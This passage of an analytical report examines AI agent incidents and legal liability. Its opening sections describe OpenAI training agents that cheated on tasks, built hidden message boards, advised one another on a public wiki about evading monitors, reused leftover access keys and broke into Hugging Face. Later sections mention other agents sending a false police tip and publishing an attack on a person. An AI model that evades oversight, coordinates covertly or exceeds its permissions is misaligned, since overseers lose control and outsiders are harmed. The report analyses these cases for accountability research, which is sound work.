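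Removing all the unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful, because some may be solvable but very hard. A better option would have been to let an agent report that a task seemed impossible and end the run without a penalty. OpenAI has since begun training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop.

These causes are hard to weigh against one another because each made the others worse. A persistent model is less dangerous with a small budget, and an impossible task does less harm when an agent gives up easily. But OpenAI controlled all of them, so it didn't need to know exactly how much each one contributed before it acted. It could have made whichever change was easiest, and running its existing monitors was probably among the easiest.

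### A memory nobody had designed

Using a server meant for installing software, the agents made a shared memory, which OpenAI had not given them. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI says these message boards typically began when one agent saved a note for its own use, and other agents then noticed it and realised they could communicate.

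This memory allowed work to continue after the agent that began it had stopped. The agent that started the main board on 8 July had an impossible task and a limited budget. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself on the board and asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent sent them, and its successor then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this successor.

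OpenAI accidentally ran the removal test during the pause in early July, when it rebuilt the server and erased the board. The agents had a new board within a day of the tests resuming, so the behaviour did not depend on the erased messages. The agents could still write to a shared server, and their model had gone through training while the earlier board existed, which may have taught it to look for one. To prevent a new board, OpenAI would have had to remove the shared storage or train the model differently.

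Files can also outlast every agent that used them. On 19 July, an agent running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain control of it.

An investigator who looks only at an agent's official memory files can therefore miss much of its memory. Anything that one run can write and a later run can read may serve as memory, including file names, server logs and public web pages. The furniture importer's assistant could use its drafts folder or a shared calendar this way. A supplier's reply that quotes the assistant can also return its earlier words to it.

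OpenAI's agents also kept a message board on a website that OpenAI did not control, so rebuilding OpenAI's own servers would not have erased their notes. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes findings by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. For about two months, agents used a nearly abandoned programming wiki to exchange advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors, making more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

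Shared notes make it less clear who gave an instruction. One agent reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the shared board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. No person had authorised the attack, only the other agent's message. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, so the messages did not make the behaviour inevitable.

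### When every missed chance belongs to one company

In the earlier incidents, an investigator could ask which party had been able to prevent each step. Here the answer is nearly always OpenAI, so an outsider such as Hugging Face can ask OpenAI for an explanation without first knowing whether a trainer or an on-call engineer made the decisive mistake.

Holding "the company" accountable is too vague within OpenAI. The team that saw the board in May, the staff who let the test continue in June and the leaders who restarted it in July each knew only part of what was happening. A single company can have the same gaps between teams that other deployments have between companies. OpenAI's new procedure is supposed to establish who can pause a run, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart. The furniture importer's one-page record does the same for a single assistant.

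Because it filled every role, OpenAI could trace the behaviour in the attack back to the training runs, and could change the model, the scaffold and the test without persuading anyone else. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the internal model. A deployer that rents its model from another company could not have traced the behaviour back to training or changed the model on its own.

The disadvantage is that no one else had both the records and a reason to question OpenAI's interpretation of them. Hugging Face had only its own records, which covered what the agents did on its systems but not why, or what OpenAI knew beforehand.

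### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that some early signals should have prompted a response sooner. Its technical report also describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in an outlier scenario. These events may rarely occur together, but they were not individually rare. OpenAI describes cheating as a common problem in training, and METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some involving escapes from test environments. The wiki shows that agents had also built a shared memory elsewhere.

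Critics objected early on to how little OpenAI was disclosing. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI first described the message board in a conference talk in August, which Fortune (2026) considered unusual for a security incident. It published its technical report three weeks later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the report leaves out the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues describe what the prompt required, but its exact wording could help others judge how firmly it told the agents to stay within bounds.

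The wiki did more damage to OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters had reported it. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that anyone at the company had. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That is a fair point, but even without a standard, OpenAI could have told the public about the second message board while it was explaining the first.

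Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. This seems too harsh on the investigators, who obtained unredacted transcripts and corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. The criticism is stronger when applied to the inquiry's scope, which excluded OpenAI's own decisions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, added that groups like METR depend on companies for access and have to avoid losing it. The footnote by Wijk and colleagues supports his concern.

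According to The Decoder's summary, METR had proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The inquiry at OpenAI provided only part of the access that METR recommends.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack |
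| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

The lack of access to the training data matters most for judging whether OpenAI's remedies will work, because only OpenAI has studied how the behaviour arose. An inquiry into accountability would also need internal messages from May and June, which are not on METR's list. State officials may obtain some of these messages. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

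### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found that its models had broken into other organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside firm testing the model for Meta, had mistakenly given it internet access, so two companies shared the deployer's role. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms.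 The police had marked the tip as spam and called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

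## Applying existing law when an agent causes harm

When an agent causes harm, a regulator can punish a company for breaking rules about how it builds or uses AI, and the victim can sue for compensation. A fine usually doesn't compensate the victim, so the victim needs to know what legal role each party holds, what duty each party owed, what the victim must prove, and whether the losing party can pay.

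Courts have barely begun to answer these questions for agents. The article *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, from Compare the Cloud, covers a brief by the technology policy council of the ACM, an association of computing professionals. The council found no case law that settles which party is responsible when an agent causes harm. Lawyers have to argue from statutes and cases that are mostly about other things, such as chatbots, defective goods and newspapers.

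### Roles and duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is for a "personal non-professional activity". Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind agents, have separate duties. The Act applies to the furniture importer's email assistant roughly as follows.

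| Party | Role in the Act | Main duties | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Scaffold developer | Provider of an AI system | Design the assistant so that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
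| Plugin author | Usually none | None for this assistant | |
| Importer | Deployer | Few, unless it puts the assistant to a high-risk use | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses |
| Ines | None of her own, since she works under the importer's authority | None | |
| Outsider | Affected person | None; may complain to a national authority | |

The EU delayed some of these dates in 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also gave makers of products that already need safety checks another year, until 2 August 2028, to meet the duties for AI in those products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore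 lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI still applies from the same date as before.

An assistant that discusses delivery dates is not a high-risk system, but it could become one if Ines asks it to rank forty applicants for a warehouse job. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. From December 2027, these will include risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment. The Act's test is whether the system's "intended purpose" has changed, and it is unclear whether a single request changes it. The importer can avoid the question by keeping job applications out of the assistant's mailbox.

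An authority that receives a complaint can investigate and impose a fine, but the Act gives victims no right to damages. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in court, but AIhub notes that the proposal has been dropped.

### When an agent counts as a defective product

Compensation in the EU comes mostly from national law. The main exception for dangerous products is the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An assistant the importer bought in the spring stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. But an old agent can come under the new rules if its developer releases an update large enough to count as a "substantial modification", because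 such an update puts the product on the market again.

The revised directive lists software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or over the internet. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and a hosted model fits this definition well. If a defective model makes the assistant defective, the victim can sue the scaffold developer, the model provider or both, and each is liable for the full amount.

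Liability for add-ons is harder to assign. A manufacturer is liable for components that it supplies or agrees to, but according to the recitals, making it technically possible to install an add-on does not by itself count as agreeing to it. A scaffold developer whose product accepts plugins from anyone would use this argument, but it would be much weaker if the developer had supplied the faulty plugin with the product.

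The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish a scaffold for free are not liable under it. If a company sells an assistant that includes their code, the company is liable for defects in that code. A hobbyist who downloads the scaffold directly from the volunteers has no such company to sue.

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Someone who has never seen the agent's trace would normally struggle to prove all this, so the directive eases the burden. Once the victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively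 difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when the victim shows that it is likely.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Harm caused by an agent | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that a doctor would recognise | Yes |
| Loss of a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them free of charge |
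| Loss of a company's customer database, as at Replit | No, because the data served a professional purpose |
| Leak of a supplier's price list | No, because the loss is purely financial and the victim is a company |
| False accusation against a stranger | Not for the accusation itself |

Even Summer Yue's deleted emails would fall outside the directive if she had used that inbox partly for work. The directive, Europe's strictest rule for software, therefore excludes most of the harms that agents are known to have caused so far.

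### What British regulators expect

Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. Four regulators apply the law they already enforce: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom, which regulates communications. They cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of companies that sell such agents.

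The regulators had set out the underlying principle in March. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that agents may act with some autonomy, but insists that "this does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The paper also sorts AI services into five levels:

- A tool does only what someone asks at that moment.
- An assistant plans a few steps and leaves the user to carry them out.
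- An operator completes a bounded task, such as an expense claim, once the user authorises it.
- A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for decisions with a large effect.
- An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

These levels don't shift responsibility between parties, and the paper states that it is not policy. Courts could still use them as a rough guide to reasonable care, because an agent that starts its own work needs closer supervision than one that waits for a prompt. In March the DRCF considered collaborators "mostly theoretical". By then OpenClaw's heartbeat was already starting runs without a prompt, and MJ Rathbun had published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, apparently with no approval step. Anyone who uses the levels should classify an agent by its actual settings, since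 the same software can be an operator in one office and close to an autonomous actor in another.

The clearest British rule for deployers concerns customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplies the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the company may also have to compensate affected consumers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, though the consumer law behind it is. The rule protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover the supplier whose prices leaked, which is a business, or a stranger whom an agent insults, who has bought nothing.

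Consumer law also protects the person who uses a company's agent. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) insisted that the terms should not surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. This protection may help a user who gets into trouble because of the agent, but it gives a third party harmed by the agent no claim against Meta.

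British product liability law is older than the EU's and has the same weakness. The Law Commission's reform project page, *Product liability*, explains that the 1987 Act covers personal injury and certain property damage. The Commission provisionally proposes extending the Act to software and AI systems, covering the destruction of data, and creating a new framework for psychiatric harm. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, so victims cannot yet rely on these changes.

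### American law and the defence of autonomy

The US government would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. Relying on lawsuits makes existing liability law, which differs from state to state, unusually important.

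A victim will usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused the harm. Product liability sometimes requires no proof of carelessness, but it developed around physical goods that injure people, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

Under agency law, an employer normally pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. This rule is hard to extend to AI agents because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", like a car or a telephone.

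This can leave a victim worse off. If a clerk at the importer carelessly emails a price list to the wrong company, the clerk was negligent and the importer pays. If the assistant sends it, there is no negligent clerk, so the victim has to find carelessness in something a person or company did, such as installing a plugin without testing it. A deployer that had tested everything sensibly might owe nothing for a mistake it would have had to pay for if an employee had made it.

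Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers every role in the email assistant's chain, and it covers hobbyists as well as companies.

AB 316 changes less than its reputation suggests. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, and the law expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The importer cannot argue that it isn't liable because the assistant acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen this email. Both arguments rest on much the same facts, and a court would have to tell them apart. Unlike the first, the foreseeability argument raises questions about what the importer tested, allowed and knew.

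### Break-ins that nobody intended

Laws that require intent are harder to apply to agents than laws against carelessness. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did what the law describes when they broke into Hugging Face, but a court can't convict a program. It can convict a company, but the intent would have to be found there, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in or knew about it while it was happening.

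Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, expects cases in which an agent does something a person would be prosecuted for, but existing law holds nobody liable. He is right about crimes that require intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has this gap because its basic offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised.

His warning would be too broad as a statement about compensation. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, which requires no intent, and it would have ample evidence, including the missing monitors and the test that continued after the alert of 27 June. The type of loss would make the claim difficult, because American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, when nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged.

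The EU's AI Act may not apply to that case either. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the attackers ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had intended an isolated test. A lawyer for Hugging Face could argue that the test should not count as isolated, because the isolation failed.

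Intent is easier to prove once someone knows what the agent is doing. If staff learn on Tuesday that their agent is inside another company's systems and leave it running until Thursday, a prosecutor can argue that they intended what happened on Wednesday. This also gives companies an unfortunate reason not to monitor their agents. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company that never built a monitor is much harder to prosecute than one that switched its monitor off.

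### Two chatbots in court

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his tickets, although the airline's policy did not allow retroactive claims. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

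The case is much narrower than people suggest when they quote it as making every company liable for whatever its AI writes. The tribunal decides small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts, including those in Europe and the United States. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer and relied on information about its own service, and a stranger has no such relationship with the company.

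In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host named Mark Walters sued over what ChatGPT had told another user about him, and he lost. The user, a journalist named Frederick Riehl, had asked about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT replied with an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled money. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, so a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and as a public figure he had to prove more than carelessness. He had also suffered no actual loss.

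The ruling helps model providers when users read the output themselves, but much less when an agent writes to someone else. Riehl knew he was dealing with a chatbot, had seen the warnings and could check the original document. A supplier who receives an email from the importer's address may have none of these advantages. The importer should add a footer explaining that an AI wrote the message and may be wrong, but this is a weak defence if the message flatly accuses a named man of a crime.

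### A false accusation from the importer's assistant

Suppose a supplier emails the assistant to ask whether Pavel Horak, a self-employed haulier, is reliable. Horak has never dealt with the importer. The assistant finds a news report in the mailbox about another man of the same name. It replies that Horak was convicted of stealing cargo, and copies the reply to three more suppliers. All four stop hiring him, and he loses €20,000 of work.

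If the importer is in Germany, Horak can rely on section 824 of the Civil Code, which covers false statements of fact that damage someone's livelihood. The importer owes compensation if it should have known the statement was false, even if it didn't. Horak would argue that it was careless to let an agent write about named people without a check. The importer might answer that it had a legitimate interest in warning its suppliers, which German law protects in some cases.

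Data protection law may serve Horak better. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and sharply restricts the use of data about criminal convictions. Horak must prove the breach, his loss and the link between them. The importer then avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. That would be difficult, because it had set up the assistant, given it the mailbox and let it send email unsupervised. Horak can claim for his distress as well as the lost work.

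English libel law favours the victim even more. Horak must show that the email reached other people, that they would take it to refer to him, and that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. The importer would have to prove that the email was true. Horak doesn't need to show that anyone was careless or meant to refer to him. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper invented a disreputable character called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name won damages.

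The importer would have two arguments left. The first is that no person there knew what the words were, and it should probably fail. English judges have required some knowing involvement in publishing the words, a test that has protected internet companies that merely carried other people's messages. But the importer set up a program to write and send emails in its name, so it is not a passive carrier.

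The other argument is stronger. English law protects an honest answer to someone with a proper interest in the subject, even if the answer is wrong, and a supplier choosing a haulier has such an interest. The protection does not apply if the writer was malicious, for example because they did not believe what they wrote. The importer had no belief about Horak either way, and courts have not had to decide whether a company in that position counts as honest when an AI agent wrote the answer. The defence is also weaker because three of the suppliers had not asked about Horak. Horak could also claim under Britain's version of the GDPR, which has similar rules on accuracy and compensation.

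In California, Horak has to prove that the importer was at least negligent. The US Constitution requires fault for libel in a case like this if the statement concerns a public matter, and state law generally requires negligence anyway. AB 316 prevents the importer from blaming the assistant's autonomy, but Horak would still need evidence of negligence and would ask for the test records, the approval rules and any earlier complaints about mixed-up names. California also protects some communications between people with a common interest, unless the sender acted with malice.

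If Horak were a public figure, his claim under American law would probably fail. He would have to prove that the importer knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, but nobody there read the email before it went out, so nobody could have had doubts. The intent gap therefore applies to speech too, and it benefits a deployer that never reviews its agent's messages.

Claims against the other parties look weak in all three places. The scaffold developer wrote a program that sends email, and the model provider supplied a model that produces text for millions of purposes. Neither knew of Horak. Under German, English and American libel rules, liability falls mainly on whoever made or spread the statement, and product liability does not cover damage to reputation. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the gaps in liability especially serious for model developers.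 Horak could have a stronger claim against the model provider if it had received many reports of the same kind of false accusation and done nothing, because that inaction would be the provider's own failure.

The importer can probably pay €20,000, but its insurance may not cover the claim. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions can remove cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a business policy that normally pays for defamation claims. A deployer should check its policy before letting an agent write to strangers.

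### The same email from a hobbyist's agent

Now suppose the sender is a hobbyist who restores old chairs and runs OpenClaw at home. A dealer asks about Horak, and the agent sends the same false reply to four dealers from a private mailbox.

The AI Act does not cover the hobbyist, because this is a personal, non-professional use. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, and its recitals mention private correspondence, so Horak probably loses his best European claim as well. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover information published on the open internet for anyone to read. If the agent had posted the accusation on a public blog, as MJ Rathbun did with its attack on Shambaugh, Horak could use the GDPR against the agent's operator.

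Section 824 still applies to a private email, but Horak would have to show that the hobbyist was careless. He might succeed if the hobbyist had told the agent to answer everything without asking, but might not if the hobbyist had required approval for all messages about people and the software ignored the setting. If he failed, a German court could still order the hobbyist not to repeat the accusation, because such an order doesn't depend on fault, but Horak would bear the €20,000 loss himself. The volunteers who wrote the faulty setting would owe him nothing under the Product Liability Directive, both because their code was free and because the directive doesn't cover this loss.

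English libel law makes no exception for hobbyists, so Horak's case there is almost as strong as before. In California he still has to prove negligence, and AB 316 still removes only the defense that the agent acted by itself.

| Place | Claim against the company | Claim against the hobbyist | When Horak has no one to make him whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | GDPR; section 824 if it was careless | Section 824 if careless; GDPR if the agent posted publicly | A careful hobbyist's agent wrote privately |
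| England | Libel; data protection | Libel; data protection if the agent posted publicly | The protection for honest answers applies; nobody can identify the hobbyist |
| California | Libel if it was careless | Libel if careless | The deployer took reasonable care; Horak is a public figure; nobody can identify the hobbyist |

Even a good claim is of little use if Horak can't find the person to sue. English courts can order a company caught up in a wrong, such as a mail service, to reveal who was behind it. In the United States, he can sue an unnamed defendant and then ask for subpoenas. Both routes cost money, and in England he normally has only one year from publication to bring a libel claim. The records may not last that long because OpenClaw deletes old log files when it restarts, so Horak should write to the sender's address at once and ask whoever reads it to keep everything.

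If the accusation were on a public website, Horak could seek a remedy from the site. In England, a website operator can lose its main defence if Horak can't identify the author and sends a proper notice of complaint, and the operator then fails to follow the official procedure for handling it. EU law protects a site unless it learns that the material is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. Under these rules, Horak may get the accusation taken down, but a site that complies doesn't have to pay him damages. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a site from liability for what others post, even after a complaint. It probably protects a model provider less well, because the provider's own model wrote the words, but courts have not settled this.

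A victim therefore has almost nobody to sue when the agent's operator is an anonymous hobbyist with an open-weight model, a volunteer-built scaffold and an account on an American website. Shambaugh was close to this position. Even if he had used subpoenas to identify MJ Rathbun's operator, he would probably have won no compensation for a post he did not consider libellous.

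## Choosing a rule for dividing responsibility

Horak's chance of recovering his €20,000 depended on the country and on who ran the agent. A legislature writing a new rule for agents has to decide which party pays, and whether that party should be strictly liable or liable only if negligent. The rule should compensate victims and give whoever can prevent harm cheaply a reason to do so. Rules that make one party pay for everything tend to fail at one of these goals.

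### The deployer pays

The deployer chose the goal, granted the permissions and benefits from the work. It is also the easiest party for a victim to find, at least when the agent writes from a company address.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar rule from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. The theory starts from the premise that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf, and Burgess derives from it a "Downstream Principle" that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. A model only returns text, which the software around it doesn't have to act on. The owner doesn't have to run that software, and the user doesn't have to use it. Responsibility therefore accumulates at the end of the chain, and Burgess expects attempts to shift it back to the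 supplier to lead to frustration.

But people can refuse only what they can see, and Ines never saw the competitor's address before the price list went out. Burgess admits that users often accept terms and conditions with little thought, yet still treats acceptance as moving the risk to them, except for serious bugs. That doesn't follow. The importer could have declined to use the assistant, and so is one cause of the leak, but the scaffold developer could equally have declined to ship a default that sends email without asking. Burgess also allows that negligent policies elsewhere in the chain might change how blame is divided, which concedes much of the objection.

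*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would often excuse the person who gave the instruction. In one of its cases, taken from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. The hirer sets the result, but the contractor chooses the method, and the hirer is generally not liable for it. Yao would instead assign responsibility to whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

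One weakness of the comparison is that a victim can sue a human contractor but not an agent, so excusing the hirer leaves the victim with no one to sue unless a second rule provides another defendant. The comparison also gives deployers a reason to be vague, because a deployer that specifies less controls less. Yao addresses the vagueness problem by letting courts treat a user's knowing grant of blanket authority as the user's own negligence, and the test would not work without that addition.

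Defenders of the deployer rule can reply that a deployer who can't build protections can still choose a safer scaffold or buy insurance. That is reasonable to expect of a furniture importer, but much less so of a man who wants to give a talk.

### The model provider pays

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, wrote the principles it learned to follow, or set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. On this view, anyone who reports that a model "went rogue" is describing a gap in those people's judgement as an act of the machine. Since every copy of a model has the same weights, a flaw in any of these inputs reaches every deployment at once. That is the best reason to make the provider pay, because the provider can correct the flaw for everyone, while each deployer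 could only work around it.

Singhal proposes that a developer that keeps its methods closed should be legally responsible for every reported effect of its model, unless it can show that the model did not cause the harm. A developer that registers its training and operating practices with a public authority would instead be judged against a recognised standard.

Singhal considers the strongest objection to be that AI companies' safety frameworks already assess deployment risks and assign responsibility inside the company. Singhal replies that the companies choose which risks to assess, set the thresholds and decide whether their own measures are good enough. This is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it doesn't establish that providers should compensate victims.

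In the case of the leaked price list, the model did write the email, so under Singhal's proposal a closed provider could hardly show that its model had no part in the harm. It would have to pay for harm arising from an add-on it had never heard of and a permission it had not granted. The proposal also fits badly with Singhal's own account of risk, which holds that safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who deploy and use the model, and that each should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. On that view, the provider should pay for only part of the harm.

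A defender could reply that the provider can pass costs on by charging more for agents with broad permissions or by suing the plugin author. Large providers could probably do this for customers who use their hosted products. But they would need to see the permissions, and a provider that only receives text from someone else's scaffold often can't see them.

### The scaffold developer pays for triggers and defaults

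Few deployers decide that their agent should wake every 30 minutes. The scaffold developer sets that default and can change it for all of them in one release. It therefore makes sense to hold the developer responsible for the effects of defaults that deployers leave unchanged.

The most detailed version of such a duty is Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard. Under it, an agent should describe an act and get confirmation before doing anything irreversible, financially significant or likely to affect outsiders. It should show its sources and its uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice, and check periodically that it is still pursuing what the user wanted. Whoever controls the logging should keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Yao points out that OpenClaw-style agents need the periodic checks most, because one permission prompt at installation is little protection once an agent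 has been acting for weeks.

When an agent abandons its task altogether, Yao applies a rule about employees. An employer is liable for a delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route, but not for one who drives off on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao treats an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it as being on a frolic, so the user is not liable. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for selling a product that could do this unchecked.

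A court would distinguish a frolic from a badly chosen method by checking the trace for a human goal, steps connecting that goal to the harmful act, permission to take that act, and any confirmation before a high-risk step. In the price-list case, Ines had set a goal, the email served it, the importer had allowed the agent to send email, and nobody confirmed the message before it went out. The agent was therefore not on a frolic, and liability would fall on whoever left out the confirmation step. That could be the scaffold developer, which set the default, or the importer, which kept it.

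Yao's test doesn't choose between them, because the paper often groups "developer or deployer" together and rarely separates the company that trained the model from the one that wrote the scaffold. This hardly matters when one company did both, but when an agent is assembled from four suppliers' parts, the hardest question is how to divide responsibility among them, and the test doesn't answer it.

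Scaffold developers can also fairly object that extra confirmations may not help if users approve nearly everything, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Yao accepts that users may get used to the prompts. A deployer can also switch them off. Yao argues that an informed, specific waiver should increase the user's share of the liability, but that a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" should not count as permission to send false accusations about strangers. That seems right, and it gives developers a reason to offer narrow settings instead of a single switch that turns off all confirmations.

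### Everyone pays according to control

All three single-party rules ignore something that another party could have done. Hu and colleagues would divide responsibility instead. Party p's share of a harm ω is ρ(p, ω), and it follows two conditions:

ρ(p, ω) ∝ κ(p, ω, τ) × 1[p could have foreseen ω]

Σₚ ρ(p, ω) + ρ_inst(ω) = 1

Here κ is the party's causal contribution, the bracketed term is 1 if the party could have foreseen the harm and 0 if not, and ρ_inst is the part that falls on institutions such as regulators or standards bodies.

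In the replays of the leak, the scaffold developer's contribution was 0.38 and the plugin author's was 0.35. Ines gets no share because she could not have foreseen the mix-up. If no other party counts, the two developers split the responsibility 52% to 48%. But the formula fixes only the ratio between them. If institutions should bear a fifth, the shares become 42%, 38% and 20%, but the two conditions don't determine how much institutions should bear, if anything.

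Hu and colleagues raise and answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that keeping detailed records costs money and favours large companies. They reply that lack of trust is the real obstacle to adopting agents, so better records would speed adoption. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a two-person company pay for the logging. The second objection is that parties with different values will never agree on how to weigh legal, ethical and professional duties. They reply that each deployment should set the weights openly in advance, so people can at least see what they disagree about. But the supplier whose prices leaked had no part in setting any weights.

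Dividing responsibility creates a practical problem for the victim because every defendant can blame another. Existing law has a good remedy in joint and several liability, under which any one of the liable parties pays the victim in full and then recovers the others' shares from them. The supplier could be paid long before the developers resolved their dispute over the 52% and 48% shares.

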